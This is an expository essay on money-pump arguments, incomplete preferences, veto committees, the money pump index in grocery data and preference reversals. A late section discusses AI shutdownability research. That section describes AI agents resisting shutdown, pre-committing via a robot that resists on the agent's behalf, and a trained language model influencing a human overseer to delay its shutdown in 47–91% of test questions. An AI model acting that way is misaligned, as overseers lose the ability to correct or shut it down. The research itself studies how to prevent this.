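4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later. Giving up A is therefore irrational even if the agent goes on to keep B.

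The Precaution Money Pump adds two options to the earlier ones. A-- is A with two payments taken off, and it scores 8 and 2. B- is B with one payment taken off, and it scores 3 and 9. The agent starts with A, and the trader makes up to four offers. Accepting any offer ends the series, and an agent that refuses all four keeps A. The offers are A-, then A--, then B, then B-. The agent reasons back from the last:

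- At the fourth offer, it could swap A for B-. Its values disagree, so it might do either.
- At the third offer, it could have B. If it refuses, it might end up with B-, which is worse than B by both values, or with A, which it doesn't prefer to B. As a precaution, it accepts B.
- At the second offer, it could have A--. If it refuses, it will end up with B. Its values disagree, so it might do either.
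- At the first offer, it could have A-. If it refuses, it might end up with A--, which is worse than A- by both values, or with B, which it doesn't prefer to A-. As a precaution, it accepts A-.

The agent ends up with A-, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. A- is worse than A by every one of the agent's values, and the agent knew which offers were coming. If the argument works, the agent's preferences require the payment, just as cyclic preferences do in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson also shows that the agent doesn't have to trust itself to choose rationally after a mistake.

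The argument again involves offers that the agent is unlikely to receive. It also assumes that if some souring of A leaves the gap between A and B in place, some souring of B does too. Gustafsson finds this plausible because a difficulty in comparing two options should affect both in the same way.

This is true for an agent whose values can each block a preference, as long as the payments can be small enough. Suppose B scored 4 and 4.5, so that it beat A by only half a point on value 2. If the smallest possible payment lowered each score by 1 point, B- would score 3 and 3.5, and the agent would prefer A to it. The agent would keep A at the fourth offer, so refusing B would no longer be risky and it would have no reason to pay at the start.

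### Whether the past can break a tie

An agent that follows Thornley's rule doesn't pay either. The table compares it with an agent that takes precautions in the way described above.

| Offer | What the agent could accept | With precaution | With Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A- | Accepts | Refuses, because it can still get A |
| Second | A-- | May do either | Refuses, because it turned down A- |
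| Third | B | Accepts | May do either |
| Fourth | B- | May do either | Refuses, because it turned down B |

The difference comes from the fourth offer, where an agent that follows the rule knows it will refuse B-. It can therefore safely turn down B, and if it refuses to pay, it will end up with A or B. A is better than A- by both values, and B is not worse than A- by both. Even a cautious agent would have no reason to pay at the first offer.

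But the rule violates separability. At the fourth offer, the agent refuses B- because it could once have had B. If A and B- had been its only options from the start, it might have chosen either. Gustafsson would again call the lost chance at B a sunk cost.

He considers the objection that an agent certain of how it will break ties seems to need no precaution. He replies that his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. In his view, the objection would succeed only if breaking the tie differently were irrational, and separability rules that out.

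However, the agent can follow Thornley's rule without claiming that breaking it would be irrational. Gustafsson agrees that keeping A at the fourth offer isn't irrational. An agent that always keeps it, perhaps out of habit, never pays. Gustafsson could still say that turning down B at the third offer was irrational, but the agent has A and all its money, so it hasn't lost anything by either value.

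The rule also doesn't seem to have the usual drawback of caring about sunk costs. People who care about them often give up something they would prefer, such as an evening at home, because they have already paid for a bad film. Thornley's agent never gives up anything it prefers, because it uses the past only to choose between options it has no preference between.

Letting the past matter in this way isn't unusual. Wentworth gives the example of preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. His committee with vetoes also depends on the past, because it keeps whichever topping it already has, pepperoni or mushrooms. In the Precaution Money Pump, the committee would keep A throughout, since at least one member would object to each offer.

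The main practical limit of Thornley's rule is that the agent has to remember what it has turned down. If it forgets about A after taking B, it may accept A-. A committee that only compares each offer with what it has now doesn't need to remember, because it would have refused to trade A for B.

Recent papers still disagree about whether incomplete preferences are irrational. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) develops an account of rational decisions with such preferences, and describes completeness as neither a compelling requirement of rationality nor psychologically plausible. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) cites Gustafsson's book and a forthcoming paper of his as arguments that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to money pumps.

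Elga and Gustafsson's new pump doesn't add to the case against gaps. At one step, they compare two bets after the agent has learned a certain fact and reason that it must either prefer the first or find the second at least as good. An agent with a gap between the bets does neither, so the proof fails for that agent.

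## Look for gains that every value would welcome but the agent refuses

No trader can pump a committee with vetoes, but the vetoes can block a gain that every member wants. Take the two-value agent from the single-souring pump. A scores 10 on its first value and 4 on its second, while B scores 4 and 10. A+ scores one point more than A on each value, so it scores 11 and 5. The agent has A. The trader offers a free swap of A for B, and if the agent accepts, he will offer a free swap of B for A+.

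| Trade | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −6 | +6 |
| B to A+ | +7 | −5 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **+1** |

The agent refuses the first trade because of Value 1, so it keeps A. By both values, A is worse than A+, which it could have had. Yet nobody has exploited the agent, and it still has everything it started with. Similarly, an employee might refuse a sideways move to a department she likes less, even though a promotion she would love is open only to people who work there.

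In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley used this single-sweetening case against the veto policy. The veto on the first trade, which kept the agent from ending up with A- in the single-souring pump, prevents it from getting A+ here.

### Pepperoni by way of anchovy

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, make a broader case against the committee. Wentworth had defended it four years earlier, and the AI researcher Nate Soares had since changed his mind. In their example, John and David share a pizza and score the toppings as follows:

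| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, which would leave him 1 point worse off and David 2 points better off. David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would leave him 1 point worse off and John 2 points better off. So they sometimes end up with mushroom when they could have had anchovy, and sometimes with anchovy when they could have had pepperoni.

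Before any offers arrive, David and John could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. If the two swaps then happen equally often, David gains 2 − 1 = 1 point for each pair of swaps, and John gains −1 + 2 = 1. The anchovy scores cancel, as the items' scores did in the money pump, leaving only the difference between the pepperoni and mushroom scores. That difference is a gain for both, however much David likes anchovy.

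### Why the contract needs a lottery

The two swaps may not be equally likely. Suppose John and David will get just one offer. There is a 20% chance they will have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and an 80% chance they will have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David expects to lose 0.4 points (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4), so he won't sign.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery, drawn as soon as the contract is signed, to decide who gives up a veto. If John always gives up his and David gives up his with probability 1/4, each swap happens 20% of the time. John and David then each gain 0.2 points on average.

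They argue that suitable probabilities exist whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. The lottery leaves the third option as likely as before and moves some probability from the worse of the other two to the better. They conclude that an agent has no such gains left only when its choices fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. But the agent must have some chance of getting the relevant offers. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, John would gain nothing from David giving up his veto, so they have no reason to bargain.

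### A gain on average, but in no single case

To see the effect of the contract over several offers, suppose John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. That makes 64 equally likely series of offers. The table shows how many leave them with each topping.

| | Both keep their vetoes | Both give one up | John gives his up, David does so two times in three |
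|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| David's average score | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's average score | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

With these offers, David gains a little even without a lottery. The lottery returns the chance of anchovy to 9 in 64, so the contract's only effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni in 3 of 64 cases. Each member gains about 0.05 points on average.

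But in any one series of offers, the contract never gets them pepperoni instead of mushroom. When both give up a veto, it changes the result in only 8 of the 64 series. In three of them, they get anchovy instead of mushroom, and John is worse off. In the other five, they get pepperoni instead of anchovy, and David is worse off. With the lottery, too, one of them gets a topping he likes less whenever the contract changes the result.

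This result is weaker than in the money pump or the single-sweetening case, where the agent got something worse by every value than another outcome it could have had. Here, the committee's *plan* is worse by every value than another plan, but only on average. We can say in advance that both members should sign the contract, but once they have their mushroom pizza, we can't say that the contract would have given them both something better.

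It isn't obvious which comparison should count. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* discusses the Never Worse Principle, under which you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Keeping the vetoes never does worse than the contract in this sense, because in each series at least one member doesn't prefer what the contract would have given. So a committee that accepts the principle needn't regret keeping its vetoes.

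However, Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it obeys this principle. A coin toss shows how the two can conflict. Consider three plans for an agent with a gap between A and B that a small sweetening doesn't close:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B |
| Reversed | B | A |
| Sweetened | A+ | B+ |

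The sweetened plan beats the original one however the coin lands. The original and reversed plans give the same chances of the same things, so it seems natural to be indifferent between them. By transitivity, the agent should then prefer the sweetened plan to the reversed one. But the reversed plan never does worse than the sweetened one, since the agent has no preference between B and A+ or between A and B+.

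John and David should probably go by the averages if they share a pizza every week, because over enough weeks each is almost certain to be better off. If they share only one pizza, the case for signing is less clear and depends on how much weight they give to chances they had but didn't benefit from.

### What the contract takes for granted

The contract has to be binding. When an offer comes that a committee member would have vetoed, he will want his veto back, and keeping his word gains him nothing from that offer. The committee therefore needs something like the resolute choice that would have saved an agent from the Upfront Money Pump.

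John and David also need similar beliefs about the offers they will get. Suppose again that there will be only one offer. David thinks that pepperoni for anchovy is four times as likely as anchovy for mushroom, and John thinks the reverse. David will sign only if John is more than twice as likely as David to give up a veto. John will sign only if he is less than half as likely as David to give one up, so no lottery satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell list this weakness themselves, and suggest that bets or insurance between the members might solve it.

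They list three other weaknesses:

- **Looking ahead only once.** The members think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This would make sense if somebody else chose the agent's preferences beforehand, such as a designer, or if evolution or training shaped them.
- **Trading down.** In the example, John and David can swap whatever pizza they have for the one on offer. If each offer were for a particular topping, they might want mushroom in order to swap it with a vegetarian who has sausage. The scores would then have to include what each topping could lead to.
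- **Changing circumstances.** Those scores would fall as time ran out, or if fewer vegetarians turned up than expected. The contract would have to allow for this, so it might need to specify a whole policy instead of a fixed set of preferences.

They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

### Does the agent have to close its gaps?

Thornley replied that the argument applies only to one short-sighted way of choosing, in which the agent compares each offer with what it has now. The agent could instead compare whole series of trades, and reject a series if another available one is better by some value and worse by none. In the single-sweetening case, this rules out keeping A. The agent swaps A for B and may then take A+ or stay with B. It still has a gap between B and A+, but it no longer ends up with something worse by both values than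 what it could have had.

An agent that doesn't know A+ is coming may still keep A. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. He adds that the agent won't change its preferences because of a gain it never knew about.

Wentworth answered that an agent may think about the future and still not know which offers it will get. But such an agent can take the chances into account. If there is a 50% chance that the trader will offer A+ after the first swap, and the agent would accept, then swapping A for B is worth an average of 7.5 points by each value. Keeping A is worth 10 by one value and 4 by the other. The swap is therefore better by only one value, so an agent that turns it down isn't refusing a gain by both. The swap would be better by both values only if the chance of getting A+ were above six in seven.

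This seems to answer the single-sweetening case. The pizza case is harder, because John and David know the chances and their vetoes still leave both worse off on average. If they compared whole plans, they would drop the vetoes and make some of the swaps that the contract requires. Thornley, Wentworth and Lorell can therefore all agree that the vetoing committee does badly. They disagree about whether an agent that does better must end up with complete preferences, which is also the issue behind Petersen's mule. Thornley adds that even if a far-sighted designer could gain by filling the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, they might have good reasons to leave those gaps open.

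### Gaps as a way to make AI systems accept shutdown

Thornley's reason is that gaps might make AI systems safer. An AI system that can achieve more of its goals by staying on may resist being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training systems to prefer one course of events to another only when shutdown comes at the same time in both. Such an agent may prefer making three paperclips to making two before an early shutdown, but it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, however many paperclips it would make in each case. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, this agent would have a reason to close its gaps, and might then come to prefer staying on. They conclude that designers can't rely on incomplete preferences for safety without finding a way round the argument.

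In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown. The table shows how many paperclips the agent makes in each case, with the probability in brackets.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized the average would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares outcomes only when their shutdown times match, early with early and late with late, and allowing shutdown is better in both comparisons. This is much like comparing two outcomes by each value, except that the possible shutdown times take the place of the values.

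One premise of the argument is that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between options it has no preference between. For instance, you wouldn't bribe an ice-cream seller to rig a wheel of flavours if you had no preference among them. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up something the agent could have put towards its goals, so the agent would be giving something up to change the odds in the same way.

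Thornley also argues that the gaps would matter mainly in training. Once the agent is deployed, every option leaves some chance of every shutdown time. Under some further conditions, he proves that the agent's preferences among such options are complete, at least when there are finitely many possible shutdown times. A contract would then have no gaps to close among the agent's actual options.

A related problem is that the agent might still gain by committing itself in advance. For example, it might build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf only if the agent gets good news about its prospects. Thornley also accepts that his agents violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory, so the threat of a money pump might lead them to change their preferences. He expects both steps to be difficult and take a lot of resources, and thinks people could probably easily notice the ways of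 changing preferences that take the fewest resources.

### Who bears the cost?

An agent that ignores its chances of continuing to run will sometimes refuse large gains. Thornley describes an agent that manages a user's bank balance and can either work or steal. Working earns $1 now and stealing earns $2. The agent has a 99% chance of still running afterwards if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. If it is still running, it earns another $100 either way. Stealing earns a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes, so the agent steals. On average, this earns the user about $3 instead of $100.

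Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this sort of loss a high "safety tax". He compares the agent to someone who reasons that he would be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar example, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Thornley says you should pay because you prefer an intact windscreen to a broken one. Thornley's agent has no such preference about when it shuts down, so it isn't making a mistake by its own preferences.

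Both points seem right. The agent that steals hasn't lost by its own values, but its user has lost about $97 on average. Thornley accepts this as a downside and says people could shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. Whether the downside is worth accepting depends partly on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks existing arguments don't establish that a system about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down.

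### What the experiments have found so far

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained AI agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Each agent went through the same world 32 times without remembering its earlier attempts. Coins counted for less the more often the agent had already chosen a run of that length. The best strategy was to pick a run length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

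In worlds they hadn't seen before, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for choosing evenly between the lengths, while agents with ordinary training scored 0. They also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64–67% for the others. A small language model trained the same way chose the longer run on 436 of 1,000 test questions and the shorter run on the other 564, and always took the best coin for that length.

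These agents don't use the veto rule that Wentworth and Lorell criticized. Cullen and colleagues count an agent as lacking a preference if it chooses at random, not if it sticks with what it has. One of their reasons is that many choices have no obvious default.

Cullen and colleagues also tested whether the language model would influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. In their sample question, doing so raises the average from 23.5 coins to 24.5, but gives the model fewer coins whether shutdown is early (8 instead of 21) or late (30 instead of 46). The model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer in 91% of 100 such questions, and the specially trained one did so in 47%. That is a large drop, but Thornley's theory requires an agent that would never do it. The specially trained model may have learned to choose at random between two options, which isn't the same as refusing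 to give up coins for a later shutdown. They plan to test this directly, in larger and more realistic settings.

Other researchers have arrived at incomplete preferences in a different way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and receives information about those preferences along with the command to shut down. Thornley, by contrast, wants his agents to accept shutdown even if training has given them the wrong goals.

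## Measure how much could be extracted

The agents in the examples so far lose one or three dollars because we chose the prices, so we can't infer from them how much a real person could lose. Economists have tried to estimate this from records of what people buy, which are much easier to find than actual cases of money pumps.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced the *money pump index*, which measures a shopper's inconsistency by the share of her spending that a trader could have taken. You can calculate it without deciding what she likes.

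### Two trips to the shop

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) works through a small case with three goods. We can call them bread, eggs and coffee, and price them in dollars.

| | Bread | Eggs | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on the first trip | $2 | $1 | $4 |
| Bought on the first trip | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Price on the second trip | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| Bought on the second trip | 1 | 2 | 1 |

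The shopper spends $11 on the first trip and $9 on the second. At the first trip's prices, the second basket would have cost $8, which is $3 less than she paid. At the second trip's prices, the first basket would have cost $7, which is $2 less than she paid. The baskets differ only in whether she gets an extra coffee or extra eggs, and each time she chose the more expensive extra.

If she had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order, she would have spent $15 instead of $20. A trader who had the first basket in stock could have earned the $5 difference. On the first trip, he sells her that basket for $11 and buys the second one for $8. On the second trip, he sells her the second basket for $9 and replaces the first for $7. He then has the same stock as before and $5 more, so the index is 5/20, or 25%.

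The index also covers longer cycles. A series of purchases counts as a cycle if, each time, the shopper could have afforded the next basket in the series, and at least once that basket would have been strictly cheaper. (After the last basket comes the first.) If p(k) is the list of prices at purchase k, x(k) is the basket she bought, and p·x is what basket x costs at prices p, then:

index = sum of p(k)·(x(k) − x(k+1)) ÷ sum of p(k)·x(k)

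This trader leaves the shopper no worse off than she would be without him. She gets the baskets she chose at the shop's prices, and she would have spent the extra $5 anyway. The index therefore measures waste whether or not a trader exists, and Echenique and colleagues call their trader a fictional character.

Kader also describes a trader who sells upgrades, which is closer to the usual money pump. On the first trip, the shopper turned down the second basket and $3 in change, so the trader could charge her $3 to swap the second basket for the first. On the second trip, she turned down the first basket and $2 in change, so he could charge her $2 to swap back. Like Grace's agent, which sold an apple for $1 and bought it back for $2, she uses a different valuation for each trade.

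### What the $5 is worth by different values

Suppose we can express one of the shopper's values as a dollar figure for each basket, and score a purchase as that figure minus the price. The amount she wasted on each trip, by that value, is the other basket's score minus the score of the one she bought.

| By this value, the first basket is worth | Wasted on the first trip | Wasted on the second trip | Total |
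|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the second | $3 | $2 | $5 |
| $4 more than the second | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| $4 less than the second | $7 | $0 | $7 |

In the second row, she was right to pay $3 extra for the first basket. But on the second trip she paid $2 extra for a basket worth $4 less, which wasted $6. The total waste is never less than $5, whatever figures we put on the baskets, because she could always have bought the same two baskets in the other order and kept the $5.

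Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove this for any number of purchases. They calculate the most a trader could make by rearranging all of a shopper's purchases. She wasted at least that much as measured by every value of this kind, and exactly that much by at least one of them, so any loss beyond the trader's profit depends on which value we use.

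The result assumes that the shopper doesn't care which basket she gets on which trip. If she wanted the extra coffee on the first trip because guests were coming, reversing the order would have saved $5 but left the guests short of coffee. That might be worse by the standard of hospitality.

It also measures every value in dollars, which hides how much a dollar matters by each of them. If a dollar is worth 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1 points by values 1, 2 and 3, the agent with three values will still make all three trades at $1 each. The $3 it loses is worth 1.5 points by value 1, which is more than the difference between the best and second-best items by that value. By value 2, the same loss is only 0.03 points, which the agent would hardly notice.

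If an agent ends up with the same item either way, losing $6 is worse than losing $3 by every value that counts money. So we can use dollars to rank that agent's losses, but not to measure how bad a loss is by a particular value, or to decide whether one person's $3 is a bigger loss than another's $6.

### What the supermarket records show

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. They had the price and quantity of each purchase in fourteen categories, mostly food, such as cereal, coffee and ice cream. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, so that someone who stocked up during a sale wouldn't look inconsistent the following week.

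396 households were inconsistent at least once, and all but one of these were inconsistent over some pair of periods. The average index was about 6%, which Echenique and colleagues put at $12.80 for a household spending the average $213 a month on food. Most households had an index below 10%.

The index is an average over the inconsistencies found, and most months aren't part of one, so it doesn't mean a loss of $12.80 every month. Inconsistencies can also overlap. When Kader adds a third purchase to the example above, there are three cycles, worth $5, $3 and $7. The trader can use each purchase only once, so he can make at most $7, not the full $15.

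Half of the inconsistent households had no more than two inconsistent pairs of periods. At 6% of two months' spending, each pair is worth about $26. Two pairs that don't overlap would come to about $51 over two years, or roughly 1% of the household's food spending. A trader who could rearrange all the purchases might make more, since Lanier and colleagues show that he can also profit from patterns the index doesn't count.

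Some of that money may never have been lost. The stores recorded shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in about 14% of purchases, mostly because of coupons. A shopper with a coupon for the more expensive coffee may have made a sensible choice. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could explain the inconsistencies, and they couldn't rule it out for any of them. The test tends to miss real inconsistencies, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it ruled out that explanation in only about 5% of cases.

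They also simulated households that divided their spending among the products at random. On average, three or four of the 494 simulated households were inconsistent, compared with 396 of the real ones. This is probably because a random basket drawn from hundreds of brands contains a little of everything, so the price differences average out. A shopper with no preferences can therefore pass the test more easily than one with strong preferences that sometimes conflict.

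The opposite problem arises when prices hardly change. Suppose a shopper buys ten packs of coffee one month and ten packs of tea the next, because a different value determines her choice each month. If the drink she chooses costs $1.05 a pack each time and the other costs $1.00, she wastes $1 of the $21 she spends, and the index is just under 5%. If the difference is one cent, the index is about 1%, although her two values conflict just as much. If she chooses the cheaper drink each month, the index is zero.

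Echenique and colleagues treat the index as a sign of how much a shopper's preferences change, and they show that, for a given change in prices, it rises with the difference between the baskets. They used it to look for seasonal changes in the demand for ice cream and found none. The index averaged 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring. But they point out that shops may cut prices when demand is highest, which would hide a change in taste.

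The study assumes that households care about money and that their taste in food doesn't depend on what else they buy. The test for errors also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period. This seems reasonable for groceries, though it would fail in a month when the rent went up. The index was higher for poorer households. A dollar probably matters more to them by most of their values, so their losses may have been more serious than they look in percentage terms.

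Calculating the average index exactly is very difficult, because 26 periods allow about 44 trillion trillion cycles. Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of two, three or four periods. Kader's method puts the periods in a random order and takes 625 cycles from that ordering, some of them long. It repeats this with new orderings, usually about 1,200 times per household, and gives short cycles less weight because they turn up more often.

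On the same data, Kader's average is 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from the short cycles alone. So the original shortcut made little difference to the average here, and the new method will be more useful for longer records. Kader also reports that each household's mildest inconsistency averaged 3.4% and its worst averaged 9.4%, while the worst in any household was 40%.

### People who were traded against

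Psychologists have reported since 1971 that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Usually one is a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and the other is a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews the early experiments. In one that used real payoffs, people chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in 5%.

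The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who discovered this pattern, thought people use different standards for the two tasks. When asked for a price, people start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the risk of not winning it, but when asked to choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning.

A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how a trader could use this. After an experiment, Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but had chosen the safe bet all three times. Both bets were worth about 385 points on average. She talked him through three trades:

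1. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points.
2. He swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers.
3. He sells her the safe bet for 401 points, one more than his price.

He ends up with no bet and 149 fewer points. Because the two bets have cancelled out, he is worse off by both of his values, caution and love of a big prize, as long as points count toward each.

Before the third trade, the student remarked that he was losing money, and afterwards he asked how many times they were going to do this. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent but found it hard to say which one to change. He would still be happier playing the safe bet, and he didn't think 399 points was an honest price for the long shot.

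In other experiments, people actually lost money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe one from Chu and Chu's (1990) *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Participants whose choices and prices conflicted had to make a cycle of trades at a loss. When they faced the same bets again, they quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied what they had learned to new bets.

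The trades were compulsory, so a participant who saw the loss coming, as the student did, couldn't refuse. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people learn than of how much they would let a trader take. The design also relies on people caring about the money and stating prices that match what the bets are worth to them.

Later experiments suggest that the problem lay in the prices. Loomes and colleagues report that, after being pumped, people mainly lowered their prices for long shots, even when the bets were imaginary and the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In one version, people learned the same lesson from hypothetical examples of money pumps, so no one lost any money.

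If people simply overprice long shots, their values may not conflict. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that incentives made people's choices more consistent with their prices. When people had good reason to state their true prices, a model with stable preferences and occasional errors fitted the data as well as any model could. This explanation doesn't fit the student very well, since he thought about his price for some time and still defended it, but he had no money at stake in the interview.

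Braga similarly thinks random errors are compatible with rational choice, so we need to explain only why one kind of reversal is so much more common than the other. He notes that Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, looked instead at the total number of inconsistencies. That seems reasonable for measuring how much a trader could take, because the trader can profit from a reversal in either direction, whether or not it was a random error.

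Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can infer much about ordinary markets from these lessons, because people there seldom lose money so obviously or so soon after a mistake. In their own experiment, people traded bets repeatedly but nobody pumped them, and the reversals didn't fade. They suggest that a simple rule, such as ignoring unexpected offers at the door, protects most people from confidence tricks.

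### Language models

A language model's choices are easier to study because researchers can ask the same question thousands of times and sometimes read the scores the model gave the possible answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models on choices between investments. Each option had an expected return and a measure of risk, and the model had to answer with a single label, such as A or B.

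The models ranked investments consistently, with few or no cycles, and preferred a higher return when the risk was no greater. All of them were risk-averse, to different degrees. But moving an option within the list could change how much a model favoured it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. These effects changed the model's choice only when two options were nearly equal.

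A trader who writes the list could still exploit the model. Suppose being listed first is worth 0.3 points to a model, and two investments are otherwise equal. The trader lists the one the model doesn't have first, and charges a fee worth 0.1 points to swap. The model accepts because it sees a gain of 0.2 points. The trader then reverses the list and makes the offer again. After ten swaps, the model has its original investment and has paid fees worth a full point, although its rankings would look consistent to anyone who always used the same order.

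The model could prevent this by considering each offer in both orders and swapping only if it preferred the new investment both times. This is the same rule as the committee with vetoes, with the two orders as its members, and under it the model would have refused all ten swaps.

Models in the experiment chose from menus and weren't charged for trading, so we can't infer from the results how much anyone could extract. They also had to answer immediately, and a model that reasons before it trades might notice that its trades lead back to where it started. The study's estimate of each model's risk aversion assumes that the model's choices depend only on return and risk. A model that prefers a 6% return to a 5% one in such a test may still accept a fee, especially if the money belongs to someone else.

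## Decide what the verdict says about the agent

When an agent has paid to trade round a full cycle, we might conclude that the trades were bad by every one of its values, that its preferences are defective, or that it does worse than a consistent agent would. So far we have support only for the first conclusion, because we have compared the agent's final position only with other outcomes it could have had.

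### Comparing the pumped agent with consistent ones

Suppose three consistent agents start with A, just as the agent with three values and a majority rule does. Each of the three follows one of those values and can swap items for free.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows value 1 and keeps A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows value 2 and swaps to B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Follows value 3 and swaps to C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
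| Pumped once, $3 paid | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Pumped four times, $12 paid | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Pumped seven times, $21 paid | −0.1 | −2.1 | −1.1 |

After one cycle, the pumped agent is worse off by every value than the agent that kept A. But it is better off than the agent with B by values 1 and 3, and therefore by its own majority rule. It is also better off than the agent with C by value 1.

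After four cycles, the pumped agent is worse off than the agent with B by all three values. By Value 1, it is still better off than the agent with C, because Value 1 ranks C last. It becomes worse off than all three agents by every value only after seven cycles, when it has paid $21.

It takes this long because the best item on each value scores 2 points more than the worst, a difference worth $20. If a dollar were worth 0.01 points instead of 0.1, the agent would have to go through the cycle 67 times and pay $201.

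Any consistent agent that prefers more money to less, and can swap for free, ends up with A, B or C and all its money, so the three agents in the table cover all the consistent agents we need. After seven cycles, the pumped agent has done worse by every value than any of the three. Before that, whether it has done worse by every value depends on which consistent agent we compare it with.

Free swaps give the consistent agents an advantage. If they also had to pay the trader $1 a swap, the agent that follows value 2 would pay $2 to reach B, and the agent that follows value 3 would pay $1 for C. By value 1, the pumped agent would then be level with the agent holding C after seven cycles and fall behind it after the eighth.

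An agent with foresight pays only $1 in the Upfront Money Pump, so by two of its values it ends up well ahead of the agent with B. Gustafsson describes a longer version, the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, that costs the agent over $1,000,000. In the three-value example, the trader could make three more offers before the original ones: A for $4, then B for $3, then C for $2. The agent prefers each to what it expects to get by refusing, so it pays $4 at once. With 24 offers in the same pattern, it would pay $22.

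Probably few real agents lose this much. In the supermarket records, for example, a typical inconsistent household appeared to waste roughly 1% of its food spending.

Being consistent doesn't guarantee a good result either. Thoma points out that someone might form a preference for A- over A even though A- is worse in one respect and better in none. A consistent agent with this preference would pay the dollar and end up worse off by every one of its values. Thoma would say the preference is a mistake, but an agent can make it without having cyclic preferences.

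### The choice among repairs

The agent can break its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Each reversal leaves it with the same ranking as one of its values.

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best to worst | Value that gives this ranking | Values that supported the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| A over B | B, C, A | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| B over C | C, A, B | 3 | 1 and 2 |

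The money the agent lost doesn't help it choose among the three rankings, because the loss is the same under each. The agent would have done better to keep A, but only because it started with A, so this isn't a reason to rank A first. An agent with the same preferences that started with B would have done better to keep B.

The agent can't choose how to repair its cyclic preferences by majority vote among its values, because the vote is also cyclic. The repair that leads to A is better than the one that leads to B by two of the values, the repair that leads to B is better than the one that leads to C by two, and the repair that leads to C is better than the one that leads to A by two.

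Other methods avoid the circle but add an assumption about how the values compare. If the agent adds up the points, each item gets 3, so the agent is indifferent between them and refuses to pay for any swap. This assumes that a point by one value is worth a point by another. The agent could also pick one of the three rankings at random and get 1 point on average by each value. But equal chances are fair only if the three values deserve equal weight, and an agent that cared more about value 1 might object.

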